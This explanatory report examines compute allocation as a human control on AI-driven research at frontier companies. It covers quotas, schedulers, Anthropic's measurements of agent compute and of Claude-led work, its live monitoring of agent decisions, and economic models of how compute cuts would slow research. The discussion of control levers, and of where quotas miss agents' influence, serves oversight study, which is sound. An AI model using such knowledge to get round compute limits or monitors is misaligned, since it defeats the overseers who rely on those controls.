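# Compute allocation as a human control on AI-driven AI research

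## What is compute allocation, and who decides it?

Compute is the processing capacity that companies use to train, test and run AI models. It comes mostly from graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres and connect in clusters so that many can work on one job. The usual measure is the GPU-hour, which is one chip running for one hour. Newer chips do more in an hour than older ones, so analysts often convert counts of different chips to a common unit such as the H100-equivalent, named after a widely used Nvidia chip.

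Compute allocation is the division of computing capacity: how much a company has in total, how much goes to customers and how much to research, what each team may use, and which job runs next. For years, these decisions involved only human researchers and their managers. Research agents, AI systems that plan, run and interpret AI experiments over many steps, now use the same chips, and people still decide how much compute the agents get.

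### Why AI research needs compute

Researchers can rarely tell from theory alone whether a change will make a model better. To test a new way to filter training data, or a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers as it learns), they have to train one model with the change and one without it, then compare them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes researchers and compute as two inputs that limit each other. Researchers supply the ideas and the code, and compute is needed to run the tests, so extra of one helps little without enough of the other.

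Many ideas fail, and testing them still uses chips. In March 2024, interviewers for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, had replaced each employee, while compute grew only at its usual rate. Most said the time experiments take to run would be the main remaining limit on progress. One said there was already a backlog of jobs. Another guessed that the value of experiments follows a power law, so that a few matter far more than the rest. This evidence is limited, because the interviewers spoke to only five people, all from their own networks, about agents that did not yet exist. But the main point doesn't depend much on who was asked, because a training run doesn't finish sooner when its designer thinks faster.

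The size of experiments matters as well as their number. Small experiments use little compute, and most of the time they take goes into writing the code, so companies test ideas at small scale first and catch most of the bugs there. But some methods are only useful on large models. One interviewee gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not help the much smaller GPT-2. A research programme limited to small experiments would miss such methods.

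Useful experimental results feed into the large training runs that produce the models a company releases. An Anthropic researcher interviewed in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* said that an experiment has to justify its cost, and that useful results go up to the people who decide the large runs, who want to remove as much uncertainty as they can before committing the chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the final run for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, which is about 86 million GPU-hours at the low end of both ranges. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said the company trained its Astra model on more than 100,000 GPUs.

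The remaining large use is inference, or running a trained model, mostly for paying customers. In practice, the three uses of a company's chips (experiments, large training runs and inference for customers) overlap. Reinforcement learning consists largely of running a model and grading what it produces. A research agent also uses inference for every step of its reasoning, and that inference is part of research even though it looks the same on the chip as answering a customer. Muppidi's *OpenAI Executive Explains the Insatiable Appetite For AI Chips* reports that Peter Hoeschele, who runs OpenAI's Stargate data-centre team, said the company's models are now in more or less constant training and that people should stop talking about training versus inference. Outsiders also have trouble separating uses in the accounts. Epoch AI could not tell how OpenAI separated "training" from "research"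 in its 2024 spending, so it added the two together.

### Four decisions

What a research agent can run depends on four decisions, and different people make them on different timescales.

A company's top executives decide how much compute it has in total, because the sums are enormous. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Fortune (2025) reported that Brockman is in charge of chips and data centres at OpenAI, and *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner* (The Verge, August 2026) describes him as emerging as the company's central decision maker. Data centres take a long time to build, so the total is close to fixed in any given week, apart from what the company can rent.

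Senior executives also decide how to split compute between uses, sometimes in a hurry. When OpenAI's image generator went viral in March 2025, the company did not have enough chips to meet demand. According to Gizmodo, Brockman said that OpenAI took "a bunch of compute from research" to serve users, and called this "sacrificing the future for the present". OpenAI later cancelled its video product Sora, and Brockman told Stratechery that a company so short of compute has to prune. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said on the podcast Cheeky Pint that he sets aside an hour a week for detailed decisions about who gets the company's chips.

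How freely compute moves between research and customers is less clear. An anonymous reader of the newsletter ChinaTalk commented that it doesn't shift so easily, because each research team gets a budget in advance and queues enough experiments to use all of it. That is weak evidence, but it fits Brockman's story better than it first seems to, because he was describing a painful emergency.

A quota is the most compute that a team, project or agent may use in a period. The best public account of how quotas work inside a frontier company comes from a dispute at OpenAI. In July 2023 the company promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to its Superalignment team, which studied how to control future AI systems more intelligent than people. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen anonymous sources who said the team never received close to that amount.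 They said that OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter, and that between reviews researchers could request "flex" compute, extra GPU capacity for new projects. According to the sources, executives routinely refused the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team of the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions, they said. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

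According to Kahn, nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20 percent in each of four years, 5 percent a year, or almost nothing until the fourth year. Any quota stated as a percentage sets neither a limit nor a guarantee until someone specifies what it is a percentage of and over what period.

Even senior researchers can have their compute cut. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back the researcher Noam Shazeer. Less than two years later, Shazeer told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute allocation in favour of another project, according to *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, 2026). He left for OpenAI shortly afterwards.

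A company can let an agent submit jobs under the account of the researcher who started it, so the agent competes with that researcher's human colleagues for the team's quota. Or it can give agents their own account and compute limit, which makes their compute use much easier to see and cut.

### How a scheduler orders jobs

The last decision is the order in which jobs run. A program called a scheduler determines which jobs run on a cluster, where and when, under rules that people wrote. Infrastructure engineers usually maintain the scheduler, and research managers tell them whose work is urgent.

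A job is a program submitted with a request for compute, say 64 GPUs for ten hours. The scheduler checks the request against the quota and, if it fits, puts the job in a queue. The job's position depends on its priority and how long it has waited. Under a fair-share rule, it also depends on the team's recent use, so a team's jobs move up if it has recently used less than its share and down if it has used more.

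Large jobs are hard to schedule because the chips they need, say 512 at once, almost never become free at the same time. The scheduler can hold chips as they become free until it has enough, possibly using them for short jobs that will finish in time. Or it can preempt lower-priority jobs, which means stopping them to make room. A preempted job normally restarts from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of its progress, and loses any work done since. Some schedulers also use time-slicing, in which several jobs take turns on the same chips. *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, from Ai2, a non-profit AI institute in Seattle, describes a scheduler that combines time budgets, fair shares and time-slicing to shorten waits and prioritize high-impact research.

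Ai2's engineers also want to keep the cluster full, a goal that can conflict with limiting agents' compute. Many clusters treat a quota as a guaranteed share and let a team borrow idle chips beyond it until the owner wants them back. This makes sense for human teams, who run out of experiments that are ready to run, but agents might always have jobs waiting. If they do, a scheduler that lends out every idle chip will lend many to agents, and the quota will stop working as a limit. A company that wants a firm limit on agents has to enforce it even when that leaves chips idle.

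### An invented example

Suppose a company has a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. The example is made up, but the 12 percent used below matches Anthropic's estimate of the AI-driven share of its research compute in one week of July 2026, which EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

A week has 168 hours, so the cluster supplies 1.68 million GPU-hours a week. Executives give 60 percent to research, which comes to 1,008,000. Research managers let agents use 12 percent of that, or 120,960 GPU-hours, the same as 720 chips running day and night. A modest experiment might take eight GPUs for eight hours, which is 64 GPU-hours. The agents can run 1,890 of those a week. They can also run fewer and larger ones:

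| Size of each experiment | GPU-hours each | Experiments per week |
|---|---|---|
| 8 GPUs for 1 hour | 8 | 15,120 |
| 8 GPUs for 8 hours | 64 | 1,890 |
| 64 GPUs for 24 hours | 1,536 | 78 |
| 720 GPUs for the whole week | 120,960 | 1 |

A run on the scale of GPT-4.5, at the low estimate of 86 million GPU-hours, would use up this quota for nearly 14 years.

The real number of experiments would be lower than 1,890 because some chips are always broken or between jobs. If a tenth of the hours are lost that way, 1,701 experiments remain. If the company counts the agents' own reasoning against their quota, and that reasoning uses 30 percent of it, the number falls to 1,323, before subtracting anything for broken or idle chips.

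Each of the four decisions can change the result. Halving the research share leaves the agents with 945 experiments. Halving the agents' share of research also leaves them with 945, but human researchers keep their chips. If the agents get the lowest priority, their quota stays at 1,890, but their jobs wait behind everyone else's and some of the week's allowance may go unused. If the company doubles its cluster and keeps every percentage the same, the agents get 3,780. A limit set as a share grows with the company's total compute, and Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year.

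None of these numbers directly limits the subject of the research. The 1,890 experiments could test data filters, ways to catch a model lying, or a training method that makes the next model much better at hacking, and a GPU-hour would count the same in each case. Limits on size do rule out some subjects indirectly, because a method that works only on very large models needs very large experiments. Otherwise, controlling the subject requires a person or program to check what each job is for. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every workload with its type, user, chip and GPU-hours, and then separate research that makes models more capable from research that doesn't. This sorting is a different task from setting the quota and is harder to do.

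### The claim about control

AI companies have had to ration good ideas, engineers who can turn them into working code, and chips. Working code is already becoming less scarce. According to Anthropic's 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude can match or outperform skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment, though it remains much weaker at choosing goals. If that gap also closes, and AI supplies both the ideas and the code, compute may be the scarce input that people still allocate, and allocating it may be their strongest remaining way to control AI research.

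In September 2026, days after its chief executive called for a coordinated slowdown, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes compute allocation as one of three things to track. Anthropic's reason, quoted in Wheatley (2026), *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, is that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and could be "a critical lever" in slowing it.

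The claim requires compute to be scarce enough that withholding it slows the research down, and recent evidence seems to point the other way. METR, an outside evaluator, had unusual access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that progress was roughly twice as fast as before and observed no bottleneck that would stop it from speeding up further. Readers cannot check the finding about bottlenecks because Anthropic redacted that part, along with most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

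Even if the finding is accepted, it describes a company that keeps buying more compute. A shortage is hard to observe while supply is growing that fast, so the lack of an observed bottleneck is poor evidence about what would happen if supply were fixed. Tadepalli goes further and argues that Anthropic had good reason to expand its research compute as AI made its researchers more productive. After accounting for that expansion, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI itself, compared with METR's 80 percent, and concludes that the case for restricting research compute is stronger than it would be under METR's estimate.

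## How is compute divided today, and how much do AI agents use?

A limit on agents' compute matters more if agents already use a lot of it. Almost all the public evidence on their use comes from Anthropic, which published a breakdown of one week's research compute in September 2026 and filed its accounts with US regulators in October. For the other leading companies, outsiders can estimate total compute but not how much of it goes to agents.

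### How much compute the companies have

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the compute used by five developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. It counts compute by user rather than owner because OpenAI and Anthropic rent virtually all of theirs from cloud companies. To add up different chips, Epoch AI compares each chip's rated number of 8-bit operations per second with the H100's 1,979 trillion. The totals therefore measure capacity and count idle chips in full.

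Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's computing power from the electricity capacity of its data centres, which OpenAI has put at 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year resembled the mix Nvidia was selling at the time, then calculates how many of each type that much power could run. This gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. As a check, Epoch AI also made an estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending and the rental price of a GPU-hour, and got 1.64 million. That agreement is reassuring because errors in the power figures wouldn't affect the spending figures. The two estimates for the end of 2024 were further apart, at 384,000 and 506,000.

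The estimate for Anthropic is less certain. It relies mainly on a memo OpenAI wrote for its own investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Because OpenAI may have been biased in describing a competitor, Epoch AI allowed for anything from 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. The central estimate is 1.1 to 1.3 million H100-equivalents, depending on how much of the total consists of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less computing per watt than Nvidia's newest chips. Reported spending suggests a lower total. Anthropic spent about 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025, but according to the memo it had about three-quarters as much power. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain the gap. Epoch AI also estimates that a single Amazon campus in Indiana, reportedly built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, which makes a total above a million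 plausible.

Google DeepMind, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI are harder still to estimate, because each belongs to a larger company that also uses chips for other things. Epoch AI tries to exclude "core business" uses, such as recommending advertisements, and chips that the parent company rents to others, as Google does with Anthropic. But it isn't sure how much of DeepMind's research supports Google's ordinary products.

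Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI accounted for 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that all five developers together probably accounted for less than half. If OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents were 10 to 15 percent of the world's supply, half the supply was between 5.8 and 8.7 million. Subtracting OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute leaves roughly 3 to 6 million at most for the other three combined.

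All these totals combine research with inference for customers. Apart from Anthropic, none of the five appears to have published how it divides its research compute between safety and capability research, or between people and agents.

### Research and paying customers

*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Most of that, more than $4.4 billion, went to research and development. Anthropic estimated that less than a third, or under $3 billion, served customers. US companies must describe their finances to regulators before first selling shares to the public. Anthropic's filing, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated October 26, was a preliminary version that the company could still change.

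The total comes from bills that Anthropic has to pay, but dividing it requires judgement because some work is hard to classify. For example, a company may answer a customer's question and later train a model on the exchange. Dean and Larsen give that case its own category in their proposed disclosure.

Contracts with cloud companies complicate the categories further. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Claude. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic pays for the compute behind those sales and counts all the revenue as its own. This compute was roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's total in 2025, and the $8.9 billion presumably includes the equivalent for 2026. Before 2026, by contrast, OpenAI didn't pay for the compute Microsoft used to sell OpenAI's models, and counted only 20 percent of the revenue. A breakdown of OpenAI's compute on that basis would show a smaller share for customers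 than Anthropic's method would, even if the two companies' models did the same work.

Epoch AI points out that a developer may not control the chips that a cloud partner runs, and so may also be unable to move them to research. An executive who wants to give research another tenth of the company's compute has less to draw on than the total.

The split is also measured in dollars, which don't convert directly to GPU-hours. Anthropic uses Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, at different prices. If it serves customers on the more expensive chips, their share of the spending will be larger than their share of the computing.

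The figures also go out of date quickly. You's estimate of third-quarter spending is higher than the compute bill for the whole first half, although the estimate also includes infrastructure.

### One week of research compute

Anthropic estimated that safety research used about 6 percent of its research compute from July 13 to 20, 2026. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic did not count work that improves both safety and capability as safety research. It also left the compute that runs safety classifiers, the programs that check a model's inputs and outputs for misuse, out of the calculation.

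If a team finds a training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, the model becomes more useful and probably safer, but under this rule none of the compute counts as safety research. That makes 6 percent a low estimate, as Anthropic says. It also makes the number harder to inflate, because a team can't relabel a capability project as safety research by pointing to a safety benefit. Dean and Larsen recommend much the same rule for public disclosures.

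Press accounts disagree about what the 12 percent from the same week measures. EconoTimes took it as the AI-driven share of research compute. IT之家 reported it as safety work's share of the compute used for AI-driven research. On the second reading, the figure does not show how much compute AI-driven research had in total.

IT之家's reading seems more likely. It covered the measurements on the day Anthropic released them, in much more detail than the short EconoTimes item from late October. It also reports that Anthropic called the percentages conservative because mixed work doesn't count as safety research, which makes sense for two safety shares but not for the share of compute that agents use. In support of the other reading, EconoTimes mentions that Anthropic discussed limiting the share available to research agents, and a company interested in such a limit would have good reason to measure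 that share.

Even on IT之家's reading, the two percentages together set a ceiling. Call AI-driven research's share of all research compute *a*. Safety work within AI-driven research then used 0.12 × *a* of all research compute. It can't have used more than safety research as a whole, which was 0.06. So *a* can't be more than 0.06 ÷ 0.12, or one half. (Both percentages are rounded, so the true ceiling could be slightly higher, and the calculation assumes that Anthropic counted the same pool of compute for both.)

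So AI-driven research used either 12 percent of Anthropic's research compute or an unknown share of up to about half. If that week was typical of the first half of 2026, a 12 percent share would have cost at least $530 million over six months, and a 50 percent share at least $2.2 billion. Either amount would pay for many small experiments, but outsiders can't tell from these numbers whether agents are a minor user of the company's research clusters or one of the largest.

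If IT之家 is right, AI-driven research also put twice as large a share of its compute into safety as Anthropic's research did overall. People may still lead most of the large training runs, which use a lot of compute and count as capability research. That alone would lower the safety share of research that isn't AI-driven, so the difference doesn't show that agents favour safety work.

Neither article explains how much an agent has to do before a job counts as AI-driven. A researcher might ask Claude to design an experiment and write the code, then check the code and start the job themselves. So much work now happens this way that the total could change a lot depending on whether such jobs are counted as the researcher's or Claude's. It's also unclear whether the figure covers the experiments agents start, the inference they use for their own reasoning, or both.

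Better records could settle some of this. Dean and Larsen propose logs that link each research job to the agent that started it and to any jobs and agents that the job itself started. A company could then follow a chain of jobs back to a person's request and add up the compute used along the way.

A week is also a short period for measuring research. One large training run can use most of a cluster, so the share going to other work falls when the run starts and rises when it ends. Anthropic treats the measurements as prototypes, plans to have outside evaluators monitor them, and expects the numbers to shift if companies coordinate on slowing down.

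### The 26 percent of work that Claude led

Anthropic also estimated that Claude led about 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August 2026. This estimate measures work rather than compute, so it does not show an increase from the 12 percent figure for July.

According to IT之家, Anthropic sampled its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July and extracted about 15,000 model-development tasks. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI systems carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader rated how automated it was. The grader used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, an AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt and people only supervise.

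Claude led 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February, and was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent. It was not fully autonomous in any of the work. Measurement error alone is unlikely to explain such a steep rise, but the exact level is less certain because Claude judged its own contribution and the sample came from written records, which probably miss decisions that people made in conversation.

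An AI's share of tasks can be very different from its share of compute. Suppose a team finishes 100 tasks in a week, and Claude leads 26 of them. One task led by a person is a training run that uses 50,000 GPU-hours, and the other 99 tasks use 64 GPU-hours each. Claude leads 26 percent of the tasks, but those tasks use only about 3 percent of the compute. If the team had postponed the training run until the following week, Claude's share of compute would also have been about 26 percent.

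AI's share of the compute could also be larger than its share of the work, for example if an agent ran a thousand experiments during a single task.

### Influence without compute

Suppose Claude suggests five experiments, a researcher picks one, and Claude writes the code for it. The researcher then starts the job under their own account. A record of who started each job would attribute all of the experiment's GPU-hours to the researcher, even though Claude influenced how all of them were used.

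Much of AI's effect on research at Anthropic seems to come from help of this kind. According to Globaia's summary of METR's findings, the speedup comes mainly from AI assisting researchers, and AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR's analysis covered staff interviews and about 11 weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October. Claude was leading a quarter of the work in roughly the same months, but its main effect was still to make people faster.

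The size of that effect is disputed. METR estimates that progress is twice as fast as before but wouldn't be surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Globaia reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. This doesn't address Tadepalli's argument, which concerns the compute researchers use to test ideas. But even on Tadepalli's lower estimate, AI could account for a substantial part of the acceleration, and a table of who used which chips would not have shown that.

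Small experiments can also have large effects. An agent might use 64 GPU-hours to compare two ways of filtering data, and the result might decide what goes into a training run of 86 million GPU-hours. The agent would be recorded as using less than a millionth of the compute. Conversely, an agent that spends a week trying every combination of settings on a list that a researcher wrote uses a lot of compute but decides almost nothing.

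Anthropic similarly says that safety research often needs much less compute than training a frontier model. Six percent of the compute could therefore represent more than six percent of the company's effort or useful results.

Agents also make many choices within their compute budgets. According to IT之家, Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August, and its live monitoring system had blocked about 0.002 percent of them. A second system reviews completed agent work and sends people about 50 transcripts a week. People looked closely at very few of the decisions, however many of them concerned experiments.

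A quota on the jobs that agents start would therefore not cover much of what AI now contributes. Claude could still propose experiments and write code for researchers, who would run the jobs from their own compute allowance. A limit on all research compute would cover those jobs, but it would also slow human researchers.

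## How much would research slow if compute were cut?

Economists estimate this kind of effect with a production function, a formula that calculates output from the amounts of each input. For AI research, the inputs are research labour and experiment compute, the compute a company uses to test ideas. The output is the pace at which methods for building models improve. No frontier company is known to have halved its researchers' compute to measure the effect, so the numbers in these formulas come from expert guesses, company histories and comparisons with other industries.

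### Greenblatt's formula

Ryan Greenblatt proposed a simple version in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post about Anthropic's Mythos model:

pace = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Both inputs equal 1 at their present level. Labour measures how fast people work, so a value of 2 means that everyone at the company thinks, codes and holds meetings twice as fast, which is worth much more than having twice as many staff. Because the exponents add up to 1, doubling both inputs doubles the pace.

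If a company halves its experiment compute and changes nothing else, the pace of research falls to 0.5^0.45, or 73 percent, of what it was. A fivefold cut reduces it to 48 percent of the original pace. The loss is smaller than the cut because researchers can drop their least promising experiments and design the others more carefully.

The exponents are Greenblatt's guesses. He also finds it somewhat plausible that the exponent on compute is as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7, with labour making up the rest, and the result changes a lot across that range:

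| Experiment compute left | Pace if the exponent is 0.3 | Pace if it is 0.45 | Pace if it is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 81% | 73% | 62% |
| A fifth | 62% | 48% | 32% |
| A tenth | 50% | 35% | 20% |

Greenblatt trusts the formula only for changes of less than about thirtyfold. The formula also leaves out progress from ever larger training runs, which he estimates at about a third of the total, with better algorithms accounting for the other two-thirds. So if a company halved its experiment compute while its training runs kept growing, overall progress would continue at 82 percent of its original rate (two-thirds of 73 percent, plus the remaining third). If the training runs also stopped growing, overall progress would fall to 49 percent, even though the company could still train models as large as before.

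A dispute about AI assistance gives another way to estimate the exponents. Anthropic reported that Mythos raised productivity fourfold, and estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times as large, or about fortyfold. Greenblatt's formula requires only about a 5.3-fold speedup of labour for the same doubling. Taken literally, Anthropic's figure would put the exponents near 0.25 for labour and 0.75 for compute, so halving compute would slow research to 59 percent of its previous pace. But Greenblatt doubts that Anthropic's survey measured anything as precise as labour speed, and he guessed that the speedup from Mythos was about 1.55-fold.

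### When the researchers also need chips

A compute cut would slow research more if agents did the work instead of humans, because agents need chips to reason as well as to run experiments. Suppose agents did all the research labour, and a company halved the compute for both their reasoning and their experiments. If labour also fell by half, the pace would be 0.5^0.55 × 0.5^0.45, or 50 percent of what it was, compared with 73 percent if labour were unchanged. A fivefold cut would leave 20 percent instead of 48.

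This overstates the loss somewhat, because Greenblatt's labour term measures workers' speed, and a company with half the inference compute would probably run half as many agents at the same speed. Losing half of a large group of parallel workers slows research less than halving every worker's speed. If the loss were equivalent to slowing every worker by a factor of 1.4, for example, research would fall to about 60 percent of its original pace.

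Some of the lost labour would also return as research continued. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the number of AI researchers as *A* × *K* ÷ *c*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms, *K* is the inference compute and *c* is the compute one AI researcher needs at the starting level of algorithm quality. When *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many researchers. A one-time cut would therefore reduce labour most at the start.

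A limit that covers only experiments would not reduce the agents' labour. A company might respond by moving spare chips to inference and running more agents, which could choose the remaining experiments more carefully. A limit has to count the agents' reasoning as research compute if it is to reduce both experiments and labour.

### Substitutes and complements

In Greenblatt's formula, halving compute always costs 27 percent of the pace, whether a company has a hundred researchers or the equivalent of a million. A more general formula, with constant elasticity of substitution, drops that assumption:

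pace = [α × compute^ρ + (1 − α) × labour^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight α sets how much compute matters relative to labour, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). If σ is 2 and wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use about 2 percent more compute per worker.

When ρ is above 0 (σ above 1), the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for missing compute. When ρ is below 0, they are complements, and extra researchers eventually lack the compute to test their ideas. At exactly 0, the formula becomes Cobb–Douglas, like Greenblatt's.

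If compute and labour are complements, a fixed amount of compute limits the pace of research, however many researchers are added. Suppose both weights are 0.5, ρ is −0.4 and compute stays at 1. As labour grows without limit, the labour term shrinks towards zero and the pace approaches 0.5^(−2.5), so adding researchers could make progress at most about 5.7 times as fast.

The value of ρ matters little at today's level of labour and a great deal once agents multiply it. This table shows how much of the pace remains when a company halves its experiment compute, with equal weights throughout:

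| Labour, compared with today | Complements (ρ = −0.4) | Cobb–Douglas (ρ = 0) | Substitutes (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 69% | 71% | 73% |
| 10 times | 60% | 71% | 86% |
| 100 times | 54% | 71% | 95% |

In the top row the three assumptions give almost the same answer, so even a real experiment today, in which one company halved its compute for a few months, might not distinguish them. With a hundred times the labour, the same cut would slow research by nearly half or hardly at all, depending on the assumption. Automation therefore strengthens control over compute if compute and labour are complements, even if nobody rations the agents' own reasoning, and weakens it if they are substitutes.

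The formulas also show how much faster labour would have to be to offset a cut. Under Greenblatt's formula, a company that lost half its experiment compute would need to speed up labour 1.8 times to return to its old pace, and 3.7 times after a fivefold cut. If labour and compute are complements with ρ = −0.4, it would need to speed up labour 2.6 times after a halving and about 350 times after a fivefold cut, and no speedup could make up for a cut of more than 5.7-fold.

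### What company records show

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Over this period, computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies were trying to keep costs down, the amount of compute they added per employee in response shows how readily compute could replace people.

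With compute measured in raw operations, the estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour (σ) was 2.58 (standard error 0.34). At that value, the two are strong substitutes.

But researchers may need experiments close in size to the models their company is training, and those models have grown enormously. So Whitfill and Wu also ran a version that uses the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run as the input, calculated by dividing research compute by training compute. This version gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, the inputs are perfect complements, and extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

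The answers conflict because the two prices moved in opposite directions. In both versions, companies spent a growing share of their research budget on compute. An operation became cheaper relative to an hour of a researcher's time, and companies that spend a larger share on compute as it gets cheaper are using it to replace researchers' time. A near-frontier experiment became more expensive because training runs grew faster than chip prices fell, and companies that spend a larger share on experiments as their price rises probably can't do without them.

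Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the versions. The data for raw compute are somewhat better. But adding the size of training runs to the regression completely changed the estimate, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

The data are weakest on the point most in dispute. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. That makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption. Because research compute is then training compute divided by three, training compute appears on both sides of the second regression, and a close fit was likely whatever the true relationship. Whitfill and Wu warn that the near-frontier estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. The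 employee counts include sales and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

Under the near-frontier version, a company that lost half its research compute could also halve the size of its training runs and still run as many near-frontier experiments as before. Its methods might then keep improving at the same pace. However, its models would be smaller and less capable, and methods developed for small models might fail on large ones.

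### Does compute limit progress early or late?

Much of the argument about ρ comes from a debate over whether AI could improve itself very quickly without new chips. In this software intelligence explosion, AI researchers would find better algorithms, which would produce more and better AI researchers, and progress would keep speeding up. Whitfill and Wu assume that the rate of improvement in algorithms is proportional to *A*^φ × *F*^λ, where *F* is research effort (the output of the production function), φ measures whether ideas get easier or harder to find, and λ allows for the waste when many researchers work at once. If compute and labour are substitutes, an explosion requires φ + λ to be above 1, which might be true. If they are complements, it requires φ alone to be above 1, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without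 AI.

Epoch AI has argued that compute and labour are more likely to be complements than substitutes, in a passage Tom Davidson quotes in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Epoch AI knew of no good estimate for AI research, so it looked at other industries, where inputs are often complements. Oberfield and Raval's study of US manufacturing found an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch AI concluded that at this value a software explosion would die out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

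Davidson replies that manufacturing is a poor guide, because a washing-machine factory has fewer ways to use extra thought than AI research does. The economic estimates of ρ he had heard of run from −1.2 to −0.15. A ρ of −0.5 would limit progress to 4 times today's pace, even with trillions of superintelligent researchers. At −0.2 the ceiling is 32 times, and at −0.1 it is 1,024 times. Most of the estimates imply a ceiling below 10, which Davidson considers implausible because researchers with unlimited time could run smaller experiments, stop bad ones early, optimise every piece of software and come up with much better ideas.

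Davidson also objects that the estimates are extrapolated too far beyond their data. They typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion could multiply labour by thousands or more. The data cover larger workforces, but not workers who become smarter or think faster. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would go six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one.

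Studies over longer periods also tend to find weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because companies need time to reorganise around a new mix of inputs. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise in days or weeks. He adds that, in principle, enough AI researchers could do an experiment's calculations in their heads and need no compute for it. This last point is less useful for judging a limit on compute, since those researchers would run on chips too.

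Davidson also argues that the real input to research is experiments, and that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a company can run twice as many tests at that level on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments matter, and that a company can't run more of those. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past decade, so the number of near-frontier experiments must have fallen, yet algorithms kept improving. If he is right that the number fell, that also undermines the constant ratio in Whitfill and Wu's data.

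But researchers don't measure how fast algorithms improve well enough to be sure that progress kept its pace. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that relaxing some usual statistical assumptions can change estimates of software progress nearly tenfold. It also presents evidence that much of the measured gain may come from a handful of changes that help more as models get larger. Tests on small models would understate the benefit of these changes, which supports the sceptic's view that some experiments have to be big.

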